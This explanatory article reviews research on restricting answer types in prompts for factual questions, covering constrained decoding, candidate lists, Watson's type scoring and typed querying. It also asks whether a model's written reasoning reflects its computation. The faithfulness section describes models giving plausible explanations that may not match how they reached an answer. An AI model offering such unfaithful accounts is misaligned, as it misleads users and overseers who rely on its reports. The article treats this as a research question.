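# Restricting the answer type in prompts for factual questions, and whether a model's stated reasoning matches its computation

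## What does it mean to restrict the answer type and to ask for reasoning?

The wording of a prompt affects how large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer factual questions. One common addition to a prompt restricts the answer type by naming the kind of thing the answer must be, such as a city, a year, yes or no, or one of four options. Another asks the model to write out its reasoning, usually before it answers. A prompt can make answers more accurate even when the written reasoning explains very little about the computation behind them, so accuracy and the match between reasoning and computation are separate questions.

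### How a model answers from memory

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For any text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software then picks one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product:

P(answer) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × P(token 3 | prompt, tokens 1 and 2) × …

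A model asked "Where was Marie Curie born?" without documents or a search tool cannot look up the answer. If it assigns a high probability to "Warsaw", that probability has to come from its weights, the numbers that training adjusted. Facts stored in the weights are called *parametric knowledge*, as opposed to facts that the prompt supplies.

In 2019 Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, measured this knowledge with fill-in-the-blank sentences such as "Dante was born in ___". They scored each model by how highly it ranked the right word, here "Florence", among about 21,000 candidates. For some relations, the wording of the sentence affected the results, so they treated their scores as a lower bound on the models' knowledge. Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, introduced the term *closed-book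 question* for the same task in question form, comparing the model to a student who must memorise everything before the exam. They trained versions of Google's T5 model to answer quiz questions this way, and the share of right answers rose from 23.8% with 220 million weights to 42.3% with 11 billion. However, *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) argues that a model can hold a fact in its weights and still fail to produce it in reply to a direct question.

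Most of the evidence on such questions depends on two scoring methods. *Exact match* counts an answer as correct only if it matches a reference answer exactly after software lowercases both and removes articles, punctuation and extra spaces. If the reference answer is "Warsaw", the answer "Warsaw." is marked correct, but "She was born in Warsaw" is not.

*Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each independent try at the Curie question had a 10% chance of producing "Warsaw", pass@1 would be 10% and pass@10 about 65%. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) used pass@k on closed-book questions, with up to 100 samples per question.

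### One question, five prompts

The *answer type* is the category an answer must belong to, such as city, person, year or yes/no. A *type constraint* is anything that limits a model's answer to one category. Type constraints come in three strengths, shown in the middle rows of this table. The last row adds a request for reasoning.

| Version | What the model receives | What limits the answer |
|---|---|---|
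| Free | "Where was Marie Curie born?" | Nothing |
| Instruction | "Where was Marie Curie born? Answer with a city only." | Words in the prompt |
| Candidate set | "Where was Marie Curie born: Warsaw, Kraków, Paris or Vienna?" | A list in the prompt |
| Constrained decoding | The free question, with a decoder that permits only city names | Software that blocks tokens |
| Reasoning first | "Where was Marie Curie born? First state the facts you rely on, then name the city." | Words in the prompt, after a stretch of free text |

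Without a restriction on the answer type, the question "Where was Marie Curie born?" has several true answers, including "Warsaw", "Poland", "the Russian Empire", which ruled the city in 1867, and the house on Freta Street. If the reference answer is "Warsaw", exact match marks all the others wrong. Real benchmarks have this problem too. Roberts and colleagues checked by hand 150 answers that automatic scoring had rejected, and found 20 cases in which a correct answer was missing from the reference list. For example, when asked where the US launches space shuttles from, their model named a launch pad at the Kennedy Space Center, but the only accepted answer was "florida".

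Adding "answer with a city only" to a question specifies which of the true answers the asker wants. "Poland" may be true, but it is now a wrong reply because it is a country. The instruction also changes the form of the reply from a sentence to a bare name, which alone can change a score substantially. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, tested the open model GPT-OSS-20B on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries. It scored 6.0% by exact match, but 30.7% when a second model extracted the answer phrase from each reply and the scoring checked whether that phrase contained a reference answer. The gap mostly reflects how the model words its answers, so a rise in exact match after an instruction need not mean that the model recalled more facts.

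An instruction only shifts probabilities. Asking for a city makes tokens that begin city names more likely, but the model can still answer "Poland" or write a paragraph about Polish history.

A *candidate set* is an explicit list of the allowed answers, and it gives the model more information than a type does. The Curie list narrows the allowed answers to four cities, so a blind guess among them is right a quarter of the time. It also includes "Warsaw", which the model might not have produced unaided. The model can still write an answer that isn't on the list. Researchers who can see the model's probabilities sometimes prevent this by scoring the options instead of letting the model write. *Give Me the Facts!* (Youssef, Koraş and colleagues, 2023), a survey of methods for testing factual knowledge, describes a multiple-choice set-up in which software attaches each option to the question in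 turn, computes its probability and picks the option with the highest. This is easy with four cities but impractical with a very long list.

*Constrained decoding* enforces the limit during generation. At each step, software blocks every token that could not lead to an allowed answer. In OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024), the company describes this as lowering the probability of invalid tokens to 0. The remaining probabilities then have to add up to 1 again, so the software divides each of them by their sum, Z:

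new P(token) = old P(token) / Z if the token is allowed, and 0 if it is not.

As an invented example, suppose the model gives "Warsaw" a probability of 0.60, "Poland" 0.25 and "Paris" 0.05, with the last 0.10 spread over tokens that begin no city name. The decoder removes "Poland" and those other tokens, which leaves Z = 0.65, so "Warsaw" rises to about 0.92 and "Paris" to about 0.08. "Warsaw" is still twelve times as likely as "Paris", because the list of cities contains no information about Curie. A model that favoured "Paris" before the blocking would therefore give a wrong answer in the correct format. OpenAI says of its own feature that the values inside a correctly formatted reply can still be mistaken.

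When a name takes several tokens, the decoder has to track which endings are still allowed. It usually does this with a trie, a tree in which names with the same beginning share a branch. Suppose the allowed answers include the Ukrainian city of Poltava but not Poland, and the vocabulary splits "Poland" into "Pol" and "and". The decoder allows "Pol" because it could lead to "Poltava", but then blocks "and", so a model that would have answered "Poland" may answer "Poltava" instead. Ye, Jain and colleagues (2025) showed in *Efficient and Asymptotically Unbiased Constrained Decoding for Large Language Models* that blocking token by token can shift the odds among the allowed answers in this way.

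An older, closely related method is "typed querying", which Youssef and colleagues credit to Kassner and colleagues (2021). It allows only words of the right type to fill a blank. For example, only countries are considered for "The smallest country in the world is ___". Today's commercial services make it hard to restrict answers to a list of every city in the world. In *Trie Automata for Constrained Decoding over Large Finite Sets*, Xu and Bouyarmane (2026) report that OpenAI allows at most 1,000 listed values and that Google's Gemini fails at about 120. For Anthropic, the maker of Claude, they infer a ceiling of a few hundred from its 180-second limit on processing a format. Their own method prepared lists of 10,000 strings in under a tenth of a second, so the obstacle is engineering, and someone who runs an open model can get around it.

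Commercial services also combine restrictions of different strengths. According to Anthropic's developer page *Structured outputs*, a request for constrained output automatically adds an instruction explaining the expected format. An experiment on such a service therefore measures the combined effect of blocking and instruction. The format is also not always guaranteed, because a refusal on safety grounds overrides it and a reply that reaches its length limit may be cut off.

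### Reasoning before the answer and after it

*Stated reasoning* means the steps that a model writes before or after its answer. Steps that come before the answer are usually called *chain of thought*. Asking for them spread as a practice in 2022. *Techniques to improve reliability* (2022), OpenAI's guide for users of its GPT-3 models, recommended prompting the model to explain before answering, even if only by adding "Let's think step by step". One of the guide's examples combined reasoning with a restricted answer type. It gave the model a puzzle from the board game Clue and told it to go through the clues one by one, combine the relevant ones and then choose (a), (b) or (c).

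The last Curie prompt is built the same way, but finding a birthplace involves no derivation, unlike solving a puzzle. Gekhman and colleagues studied what models write before answering simple factual questions and found few logical derivations. The models mostly listed candidate answers, recalled related facts or described how one might search. For Curie, a model might recall her Polish family and her move to Paris as a student.

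Whether the reasoning comes before or after the answer matters because each token depends only on the tokens before it. If the model writes "Warsaw" and then an explanation, the explanation cannot have caused the answer, though it might still accurately report what did. If the explanation comes first, it is part of the text from which the model computes the answer. Ma and Hewitt write this second case as sampling reasoning c from p(c | x), where x is the question, and then sampling the answer y from p(y | x, c).

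The notation allows the answer to depend on c but doesn't require it to. The probability of "Warsaw" could be 0.95 after a paragraph on Curie's childhood, after a paragraph on radium, and after no paragraph at all, in which case the reasoning changed nothing. Reasoning that comes before an answer may therefore have caused it, but only an experiment can settle whether it did.

Small technical choices can reverse the order of reasoning and answer without anyone noticing. Developers often ask for replies in JSON, a format with named fields, and OpenAI's 2024 example puts a field for reasoning steps before the field for the answer. Anthropic's service keeps the order of the fields, except that it moves required fields ahead of optional ones. If a developer lists an optional "facts" field before a required "city" field, the reply will give the city before the facts.

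Many current models produce reasoning whether or not the prompt asks for it. Anthropic's developer page *Thinking* describes text that Claude generates before its reply. Developers cannot turn this feature off on several models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2, though the model may skip the step for simple requests. The format constraint applies only to the reply, so the model can reason in free text and still answer with just a city name. The free version of the Curie question may therefore also have a chain of thought behind it that nobody requested. Developers can see only a summary of that text, which a different model writes. When the visible reply on these systems gives an answer and then an explanation, hidden reasoning may have come before both.

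Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists prompts that can trigger a refusal on some of the company's models, including those that ask the model to fill in a scratchpad section before it answers or to put its reasoning in a field of JSON output. Prompts can still ask for a short explanation or for the evidence behind a result. "First state the facts you rely on" therefore seems acceptable, but "Write out your full reasoning first" might not be.

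### Faithful and plausible

Suppose the model receives the four-city list and writes that Curie's maiden name was Skłodowska, that her family was Polish and that her father taught in Warsaw, so the answer is Warsaw. Each statement is true and the conclusion is right. But the model may have reached the answer without using any of these facts. Its weights may connect "Curie" and "born" directly to "Warsaw", because the training text included many biographies that give Warsaw as her birthplace. Or the model may tend to pick the first option in a list, and Warsaw was first.

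In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation *plausible* to the extent that it convinces people, and *faithful* to the extent that it accurately reflects the process that produced the model's output. The Curie explanation is plausible, but unfaithful on either of those two accounts of its origin. An explanation can also be faithful but implausible. For example, a model might write that Curie was a French scientist and that French scientists come from Paris, and answer "Paris". This reasoning is wrong, but if those steps produced the answer, the explanation is faithful and shows a reader where the error lies.

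So nobody can judge faithfulness by reading the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human ratings measure only plausibility, since people who understood the model well enough to check the explanation would not need one. Showing that explanations help people do their work better doesn't establish faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words in a text when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with highlighted words and would make better decisions, although the highlights had no connection to how the system reached its answers. Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, reads a convincing explanation and takes it for the model's actual grounds.

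Jacovi and Goldberg also propose asking how faithful explanations are for a particular model and task, or group of inputs, instead of asking for a plain yes or no. Any explanation simplifies the process it describes, so someone who looks hard enough will always find an input on which the two differ. A model's stated reasoning might track its computation fairly well on the Clue puzzle, where the answer depends on combining two clues, and poorly on Curie's birthplace, which it could recall in one step. Measuring the difference requires intervening, for example by planting a cue in the prompt or altering the written steps, and then checking what happens to the answer.

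## How much does restricting the answer type raise accuracy?

In published experiments, restricting the answer type has changed accuracy by anywhere from a loss of 10 percentage points to a gain of 23. The largest gains come from constrained decoding with a list of possible answers, and strict scoring inflates them. Anyone can restrict the answer type by adding a few words to the prompt, such as "answer with a city only", but there is much less evidence on how this affects accuracy. The studies from before 2025 tested systems that today's models outperform, but some of those studies isolated the effect of the answer type better than newer work does.

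### Watson: types as evidence and as a filter

IBM's Watson, which beat the best human players of the quiz show Jeopardy! in 2011, searched a large collection of text for candidate answers rather than generating them with a language model. It ranked the candidates by many kinds of evidence, including whether each was the type of thing the clue asked for.

Most Jeopardy! clues contain a word for this type. One clue says that the first known airmail service took place in Paris in 1870 "by this conveyance", and the answer is a hot-air balloon. Kalyanpur, Murdock and colleagues (2011), in *Leveraging Community-Built Knowledge for Type Coercion in Question Answering*, describe how Watson used such words. Grammatical rules and a statistical model picked out the type word, here "conveyance". A search then produced candidates without regard to type, and separate components scored how well each candidate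 fitted the type word. Each component worked in four steps:

1. It found the entry for the candidate in a source such as Wikipedia.
2. It found the category in that source that best matched the type word.
3. It looked up the categories to which the candidate belonged.
4. It compared those categories with the one that matched the type word.

One Watson component used YAGO, a hierarchy of more than 100,000 types. It gave a score of 1.0 if the candidate's type was the requested type or a subtype of it, 0.5 if the two types had the same parent, and −1.0 if nothing could belong to both, as with a musician proposed for a clue asking for a country. Even a score of −1.0 did not eliminate a candidate, because Watson combined the type scores with more than 100 other measures, using weights learned from about 3,000 practice questions.

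Welty, Murdock and colleagues (2012), in *A Comparison of Hard Filters and Soft Evidence for Answer Typing*, tested whether Watson would do better if it discarded candidates of the wrong type. They ran 3,500 unseen clues through several versions of the system. They filtered candidates with a program that recognises names of over 100 common types, and also tried the same program as a soft score, which could lower a candidate's rank but not remove it. They repeated the tests on a stripped-down Watson that had little evidence beyond its search results.

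| Use of the answer type | Accuracy, full Watson | Accuracy, stripped-down Watson |
|---|---|---|
| No type scoring | 65.5% | 50.0% |
| Recogniser as a filter | 55.3% | 45.9% |
| Same recogniser as a soft score | 67.9% | 53.8% |
| All type-scoring components, as soft scores | 70.4% | 58.5% |

The full set of type scores, used as soft evidence, raised Watson's accuracy by 4.9 points, whereas the filter lowered it by 10.2. The same recogniser helped as a score but did harm as a filter, so the difference came from how Watson used the type information rather than from its quality. A filter makes every mistake about types final, but other evidence can outweigh a wrong score. Mistakes were common because the recogniser covered only about 60% of the questions. A sample of 20,000 clues contained about 5,000 different type words, including "scarefest" for a horror film, and about one clue in eight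 used a word that appeared nowhere else in the sample.

The type scores also helped Watson choose which clues to answer. A Jeopardy! player does not have to answer every clue, so IBM's team aimed for 85% precision on the 70% of clues where Watson was most confident, which they considered expert level. Adding type scores raised Watson's precision on this measure from 81.4% to 87.4%.

The gain of 4.9 points probably understates what the type contributed, because the type word was also a search term in the version without type scoring. The stripped-down Watson gained 8.5 points, which suggests that type information matters more when a system has little other evidence. Welty and colleagues add that a hard filter may be reasonable for systems with an accuracy of 50% or less, since they could not show an advantage for soft scores until Watson's accuracy had passed that level. Their table gives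 this little support, because the stripped-down system had an accuracy of exactly 50.0% and the filter still lowered it by 4.1 points.

### Ranking only answers of the right type

Watson's filter failed because its knowledge of types was incomplete. Researchers who test language models can avoid that problem because they know the correct answers and can include them in the candidate set. Kassner, Dufter and Schütze (2021), in *Multilingual LAMA*, did this with mBERT, an early Google model trained to fill in blanks using Wikipedia text in 104 languages. They translated the fill-in-the-blank sentences of Petroni and colleagues and tested the model in 53 languages.

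In the original, untyped method, the model's answer to a template t is the most probable word w in its whole vocabulary V. Typed querying replaces the vocabulary with a candidate set C:

untyped answer = the w in V with the highest p(w | t)

typed answer = the c in C with the highest p(c | t)

Kassner and colleagues filled C with every answer that their data contained for the relation. For "[X] was born in ___", C was a list of places. This excluded years, which mBERT tended to give as the answer.

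Names that take several tokens need an extra rule. For a name with l tokens, the researchers put l blanks in the template and averaged the log probabilities of the name's tokens:

score(name) = (1/l) × [log p(token 1 in blank 1) + … + log p(token l in blank l)]

For such names, mean precision (the share of questions on which the top-ranked answer was right) rose from .03 with untyped querying to .17 with typed querying. The type explains only part of this gain. In untyped querying, the model had to assemble a name by filling each blank from its entire vocabulary, and many of the possible combinations are not names. The candidate set supplied complete names and also removed problems of grammar. French, for instance, puts different prepositions before Cyprus, Mexico and India, so no single French template suits all three.

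Typed querying did not make mBERT choose well among answers of the correct type. When asked in Italian where various things were created, mBERT answered Italy most often, 167 times. When asked in English, it answered Japan most often, 170 times. Both answers are countries, as the question requires, but the correct answers do not depend on the language of the question.

Kassner and colleagues also tested whether better wording could replace the candidate set. Native speakers corrected the machine-translated templates, then rephrased some of them to elicit answers of the right type. Untyped precision in German rose from 18.1% to 19.4% after the corrections and to 20.9% after the rephrasing. In Hindi it rose from 5.4% to 6.2% after the corrections and did not change after the rephrasing. In Japanese it never exceeded 0.7%. They concluded that changing the templates does not solve the typing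 problem.

In a later experiment with BERT, the English counterpart of mBERT, naming the type even lowered precision. Saeed and Papotti (2022), in *You Are My Type!*, gave BERT sentences to complete, such as "Philip Glass plays ___". When the answer should have been a musical instrument, more than half of BERT's top answers were of another type, such as "football" or "Hamlet". Putting the name of the type, for example "the year", directly before the blank reduced average precision across all their datasets from .223 to .146.

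Saeed and Papotti then supplied the type through vectors, the long lists of numbers that a model uses to represent tokens. They took the vectors of about ten examples of a type, such as ten cities, and computed the direction that these vectors shared most strongly. That direction was closest to full stops and words like "and" and "the", so it carried grammar and little about cities. They subtracted a multiple of it from the model's input at the blank, which left the features of the type more prominent, and precision rose to .291.

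This type signal could even change the kind of answer BERT gave to a sentence. The template "[X] (born ___)" calls for a date, and BERT never completed it with the person's birthplace. With the signal for cities, BERT gave the correct birthplace in 15.3% of 1,139 cases, and in 19.4% with a refined version of the signal. With a sentence written to ask for birthplaces, it was correct in 24.4%. BERT therefore had information about types that the added words had not elicited. But BERT was trained to fill gaps in ordinary text, not to follow instructions, so its poor response to a named type is weak evidence about current chatbots.

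### Constrained decoding and the sources of its gains

The largest recent gains come from El Hamdani, Haffoudhi and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Constrained Decoding Reveals Underestimated Parametric Knowledge in Language Models*. They tested eleven open models with 135 million to 70 billion weights on YAGO-QA, a set of 19,137 questions that they built from the facts in YAGO. For the question "Which teams has Lionel Messi played for?", their method works as follows:

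1. A retriever collects every team that YAGO lists for any player.
2. Software arranges the teams in a trie under one standard name each, so that the list contains "Paris Saint-Germain" but not "PSG".
3. The model receives the question, along with examples that show it how to answer with names only.
4. At each step, the decoder permits only tokens that continue a name in the trie. After a complete name, the model can stop, or write a separator and begin another name.
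5. Software splits the output at the separators and compares the resulting set of names with the reference set.

The score is F1, which combines precision P (the share of the given names that are right) and recall R (the share of the right names that the model gave):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The reference answer to a question about who manufactured the Delta rockets lists four companies. The constrained model's only answer was McDonnell Douglas, which gave it a precision of 1, a recall of 1/4 and an F1 of 0.4.

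With this method, the F1 of Llama-3.1-70B on YAGO-QA rose from 32.3% to 46.0%. Llama-3.1-8B reached 33.0% with the method, slightly more than the 70B model scored without it. On KAMEL, a harder set of 12,200 questions that includes specialised topics such as the voice types of singers, the 70B model's F1 rose from 8.7% to 32.0%. El Hamdani and colleagues conclude that ordinary tests underestimate what models know.

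That conclusion is plausible, but the gain has at least three sources. The first is exact-match scoring. An unconstrained model, asked for the original broadcaster of the series *Doom Patrol*, replied in a full sentence that it was DC Universe and later HBO Max. Exact match rejects this reply even though it contains the right answer. The second is the standardised names. Without them, "RATP Group" and the full French name of the Paris transport company count as different answers. The third is the list itself, which contains only things that answer the same kind of question for some other subject in YAGO and always includes the right answer. It therefore helps the model much more than "answer with a company" would.

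An ablation, which removes one part of a method to see what it contributed, roughly separates these effects. The researchers replaced the list for each relation with a single list of 3,643,601 entities from all relations. This list still enforces standard names and rules out full sentences, but it barely restricts the answer type.

| F1 on YAGO-QA | No constraint | Any of 3.6 million entities | Possible answers for the relation only |
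|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 32.3% | 35.8% | 46.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.8% | 29.1% | 33.0% |

About three quarters of the larger model's gain came from narrowing the list to one relation, while about two thirds of the smaller model's gain came from the names and the format. The same method can therefore help some models mainly by tidying up their replies rather than by narrowing the choice.

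The comparison uses exact match throughout, so it does not show directly how much of the gain is a matter of format. Scoring the unconstrained answers more leniently would show this, and could make a large difference. El Hamdani and colleagues cite their earlier study of legal questions, in which Mistral-7B's F1 was 7.8% under exact match and 60.1% under scoring that accepted variations in wording. Their KAMEL results also suggest that format matters. Without the constraint, the models with 8 billion and 70 billion weights both scored 8.7%. With it, they scored 17.6% and 32.0%. The two models are unlikely to have known equally much, so the unconstrained score probably measured the form of their answers more than their knowledge.

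A short list also makes guessing easier. The researchers computed a majority baseline, which always gives the most frequent answer for each relation, such as "the United States" for every question about citizenship. It scored 5.1% on YAGO-QA and 3.4% on KAMEL, so the model with 70 billion weights was doing far more than repeating common answers. The smallest models did worse. One with 360 million weights rose from 0.2% to 3.8% on YAGO-QA, which was still below the baseline. The averages can also hide relations that are easy to guess. On questions about voice type, the F1 of Llama-3.1-70B rose from 0% to 45.3%, but there are only a few voice types.

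Most chatbot users cannot change the decoder, but they can paste a list of options into the prompt. El Hamdani and colleagues tried this with the same candidates on relations whose lists were short enough to fit. Llama-3.1-8B scored 32.5% with the list in the prompt, nearly matching its 33.0% with the restricted decoder. It found more of the right answers with the list but also gave more wrong ones. A model with 1.7 billion weights did worse with the list, falling from 8.0% to 4.3%, while the restricted decoder raised its score to 14.6%. For five of the six models, the scores with and without the restricted decoder are identical to those for the full dataset, so the comparison may mix two sets of questions.

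### Answer types as guidance in search systems

Some recent systems identify the expected answer type before they look anything up. *SAGA* (Zhang and Tsuda, 2026) describes an agent that answers questions by writing database queries against Wikidata and Freebase, two large collections of facts. A language model first reads the question and names the type of the answer, such as "person", "country" or, for yes/no questions, "boolean". As in Watson, the type guides later steps but never excludes anything, because an intermediate result can correctly have a different type from the final answer.

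Zhang and Tsuda removed this step and tested the effect on five question sets. F1 fell on all five, by 0.9 to 4.5 points and by 2.3 on average. Two other components that handle entity types during the search mattered about twice as much. Some of the losses are too small to mean much. One set has only 45 questions, so its drop of 1.75 points amounts to less than one question.

The benefit seems to come mainly from yes/no questions, which need a different kind of query from the rest. On a set of 826 questions, the agent's F1 on yes/no questions was 55.6%, compared with 25.6% for an earlier agent without the type features. On all other questions, it scored 1 point lower than the earlier agent. This comparison covers the whole system, but Zhang and Tsuda attribute the improvement on yes/no questions mostly to the answer-type step. Knowing that the answer must be yes or no may help more than knowing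 that it must be a city. The step also doesn't guarantee an answer of the right type. For example, when asked how many people live in the capital of Australia, the agent returned Canberra.

*Deliberation on Priors* (2025) describes a related system that checks a chain of facts against the requirements of the question before it answers. If the chain fails, the system goes back and tries another. It looks for five kinds of requirement, such as a date or a position in a ranking, and the answer type is the most common. With GPT-4.1 as the language model, removing the whole check lowered the share of questions whose top answer was correct from 86.7% to 82.0% on one benchmark and from 75.8% to 70.8% on another. No experiment in the paper removes the type requirement alone, so it is unknown how much of the drop comes from losing that requirement.

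Both systems take their facts from a database, so their results show that an answer type can improve a search, but not whether it helps a model recall a fact from its weights.

### Naming the type in the prompt

There is little direct evidence on the effect of wording alone. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested a current model on the same closed-book questions with and without an added phrase such as "answer with a city", and scored both sets of answers leniently enough to ignore differences in form.

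The closest recent test is in *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues, 2026). It compared minimal prompts with prompts that stated the task and the allowed labels, using ten versions of each. Part of the test used multiple-choice questions from benchmarks such as MMLU, which covers school and university subjects. The models were small, with 3 to 13 billion weights. On these questions, the fuller prompts raised accuracy by only about 3% on average, but they reduced the spread in accuracy between the ten versions from 20–30% to 2–3%. Stating the task and the allowed answers therefore helped poorly worded prompts but did little for prompts that already worked.

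This does not test the effect of naming the type on its own. Both kinds of prompt listed the options, so the model always knew the possible answers, and the fuller prompts added a task description and the labels together. The fuller prompts also lowered accuracy for every model on a task of sorting news articles by topic when the researchers compared the probabilities of the labels. Song, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways*, also found that accuracy depends on the question format, the number of options and the choice of words, but they studied five models on quantitative and deductive problems, where recall of facts matters less.

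Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) report the one relevant observation for closed-book questions in an appendix to *Inside-Out*. They wanted three open models, with 7 to 9 billion weights, to answer about 1,700 factual questions with just a name. They revised the prompts until the models consistently gave the right type of answer, such as a person when asked whom somebody had married. After that, they saw no meaningful variance in performance between prompts. This suggests that once a model consistently gives the right type of answer, further instructions add little.

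The researchers give no figures for this observation, and they say that they did not try to optimise the prompts and that a carefully crafted instruction might do significantly better. Their final prompts asked for "the correct entity" and never named a type, because the questions already implied one. Gekhman and colleagues also kept only relations with a single, clear-cut kind of answer (spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors). They excluded "Where was [X] born?" because, like the question about Curie, it has correct answers at several levels of detail. Their test therefore left out the questions on which naming a type should matter most.

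## Why does it help: does it add knowledge or narrow the guess?

A type constraint mostly narrows the guess. "Answer with a city" rules out countries and years but doesn't indicate which city is right. In the experiment that most clearly separates the two effects, nearly all of the improvement came from getting the type right. An instruction in words could also change which city a model prefers, but there is little evidence that naming a type improves that choice. Much of the direct evidence comes from BERT, so it applies to current models only by analogy.

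### Typing and ranking

Dufter, Kassner and Schütze (2021), in *Static Embeddings as Efficient Knowledge Bases?*, divide answering a factual question into *typing*, which means finding the right answer type, and *ranking*, which means choosing the right member of that type. For "Paris is the capital of ___", typing gives "a country" and ranking gives "France". They consider ranking the part that needs knowledge.

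The division can be written as a product. If q is the question, T is the set of all answers of the right type and a is one of them, then

p(a | q) = p(T | q) × p(a | q, T)

Here p(T | q) is the chance that the model gives any answer of the right type, which is the sum of p(t | q) over all t in T. Restricting the model to T makes that chance 1 and leaves only the second factor:

p(a | q, T) = p(a | q) / (sum of p(t | q) over all t in T)

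Suppose a model has to complete "Marie Curie was born in ___" and assigns probabilities as follows, with the remaining .15 on words that are not cities.

| Answer | Unrestricted | Restricted to cities |
|---|---|---|
| 1867 | .30 | 0 |
| Poland | .25 | 0 |
| Warsaw | .20 | .67 |
| Paris | .10 | .33 |

The restriction changes the top answer from "1867", which is true but useless to someone who wants a city, to "Warsaw". "Warsaw" is still twice as likely as "Paris", because the rescaling keeps the odds between the cities, as it does in constrained decoding. If the model had given "Paris" .20 and "Warsaw" .10, the restricted answer would have been "Paris", and the model would have looked more confident in that wrong answer because its probability would have risen to .67.

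So when software always picks the most probable answer, a restriction can fix a wrong answer only if that answer had the wrong type and the right answer was already the most probable of its type. With random sampling, a restriction can help even when the right answer doesn't come first within its type. In the reversed example, it raises the chance of "Warsaw" from .10 to .33 per sample, and pass@10 rises from 65% to 98%. A researcher could easily mistake that jump for recovered knowledge, although Paris is still more probable than Warsaw.

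The formula describes an ideal filter that acts on whole answers. Decoders that block one token at a time give somewhat different results, as the example of Poland and Poltava showed. An instruction in words instead becomes part of the prompt from which the model computes its answer. It replaces p(a | q) with p(a | q′), where q′ is the longer prompt, so every probability can change, and so can the order of the cities.

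Added words can reorder answers of the same type. In *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026) gave four open models with 7 to 8 billion weights prompts such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for". The right answer is Real Madrid for 2010 and Juventus for 2020. Both are football clubs, so no type constraint could choose between them, but changing the year did. The experiment shows how such reordering happens, but it can't show how often it succeeds, because the researchers kept only facts for which a model gave the right answer for at least two different years. A year also specifies which of several true facts the asker wants. Adding "a city" does the same when it selects Warsaw over Poland and 1867, but it can't help the model choose between Warsaw and Paris.

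### How a short list rewards guessing

A candidate set can raise accuracy even if it changes nothing about what the model knows. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and otherwise guesses at random among n equally likely options. Then

accuracy = k + (1 − k)/n

For a model that knows 40% of the answers, the result depends heavily on the length of the list:

| Options | Calculation | Accuracy |
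|---|---|---|
| 2 (yes or no) | .4 + .6/2 | .70 |
| 4 | .4 + .6/4 | .55 |
| 100 | .4 + .6/100 | .406 |

So lucky guesses add 15 percentage points when there are four options and about half a point when there are a hundred. "Answer with a city" leaves thousands of options, so random guessing can explain little of any gain from it. If guesses are random, the formula can also be rearranged to estimate knowledge from a score: k = (accuracy − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n). An accuracy of .55 with four options gives k = .40.

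Real options are rarely equally likely, however, so a long list protects less against guessing than its length suggests. Dufter and colleagues used questions with an average of 151 possible answers per relation, but always giving the most common answer for the relation was right 22.0% of the time, about as often as a random choice among four or five options. If the questions that a model cannot answer have the same mix of answers, a model that knows 40% of the answers and otherwise gives the most common one would score about 53%.

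BERT seems to have relied heavily on common answers. In *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021) compared the fill-in-the-blank questions of Petroni and colleagues with a new set that covered the same 41 relations but had every answer occur equally often within each relation. The five most common correct answers to a relation covered 48% of the original questions but only 8% of the new ones. BERT still gave one of its own five most frequent answers to 52% of the new questions, compared with 58% of the original ones. Its precision fell from 30.4% on the original set to 16.5% on the new one.

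Cao and colleagues then hid the subject, giving BERT only "___ was born in ___". For more than half of the relations, the distribution of BERT's answers still correlated above 0.6 with its answers to the complete sentences in the new set. Much of BERT's ranking therefore came from the wording of the sentence rather than the subject. A type constraint would not remove such a preference for common answers.

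### What word similarity achieves once the type is given

If a restriction supplies the type, a simpler method might be able to do the ranking. Dufter and colleagues tested this with fastText, a program that gives each word a fixed vector based on the company the word keeps in ordinary text, in this case Wikipedia. For each question, they took the candidate set for the relation and chose the candidate whose vector was most similar to that of the subject:

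answer = the c in C with the highest cosine similarity between the vectors for c and for the subject

For "Paris is the capital of ___", the method received the word "Paris" and a list of countries, but not the phrase "is the capital of". If it were given the same list of cities for Curie's birthplace and for the place where she worked, it would therefore have to return the same city for both.

This method answered 41.2% of the questions correctly, averaged over relations, compared with 39.6% for BERT with the same candidate sets. It also did better (33.4% against 30.7%) on a subset that leaves out easy guesses, such as the nationality of a person with an Italian-sounding name. Word association plus the right candidate set was therefore enough to match a model given the whole sentence, so a good score with a candidate set doesn't necessarily show that a model knows the relation.

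The comparison is not quite even, because fastText beat BERT only with a much larger vocabulary. With BERT's own vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens, fastText scored 26.9%. It still trailed BERT with 250,000, slightly beat it with 500,000 and reached 41.2% with a million. A larger vocabulary gives more names a vector of their own, whereas BERT has to build many names from fragments. The two methods may also work differently despite their similar scores. On average, a relation had 151 possible answers, of which fastText used 119 and BERT used 85. When the researchers removed the questions whose answer was the most common one, BERT fell to 35.7% and fastText rose to 42.5%.

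Dufter and colleagues suggest that BERT may answer such questions by a similar search for associated names of the right type. They also point out that the test gives both methods the type, so it doesn't measure whether they can find it themselves, which fastText would struggle to do. Current models would probably beat fastText easily, but it would still be useful to know how much of their score on a given candidate set a method could reach by association alone.

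### Example answers improve the type

Cao and colleagues measured typing and ranking separately. They put ten solved examples before each question, such as "Obama was born in Hawaii" before a question about Steve Jobs's birthplace. No example contained the right answer. These examples show the answer type without naming it. BERT-large's mean precision rose from 30.4% to 36.2%. The examples corrected its answers to 11.8% of the questions but made previously correct answers wrong for 5.9%.

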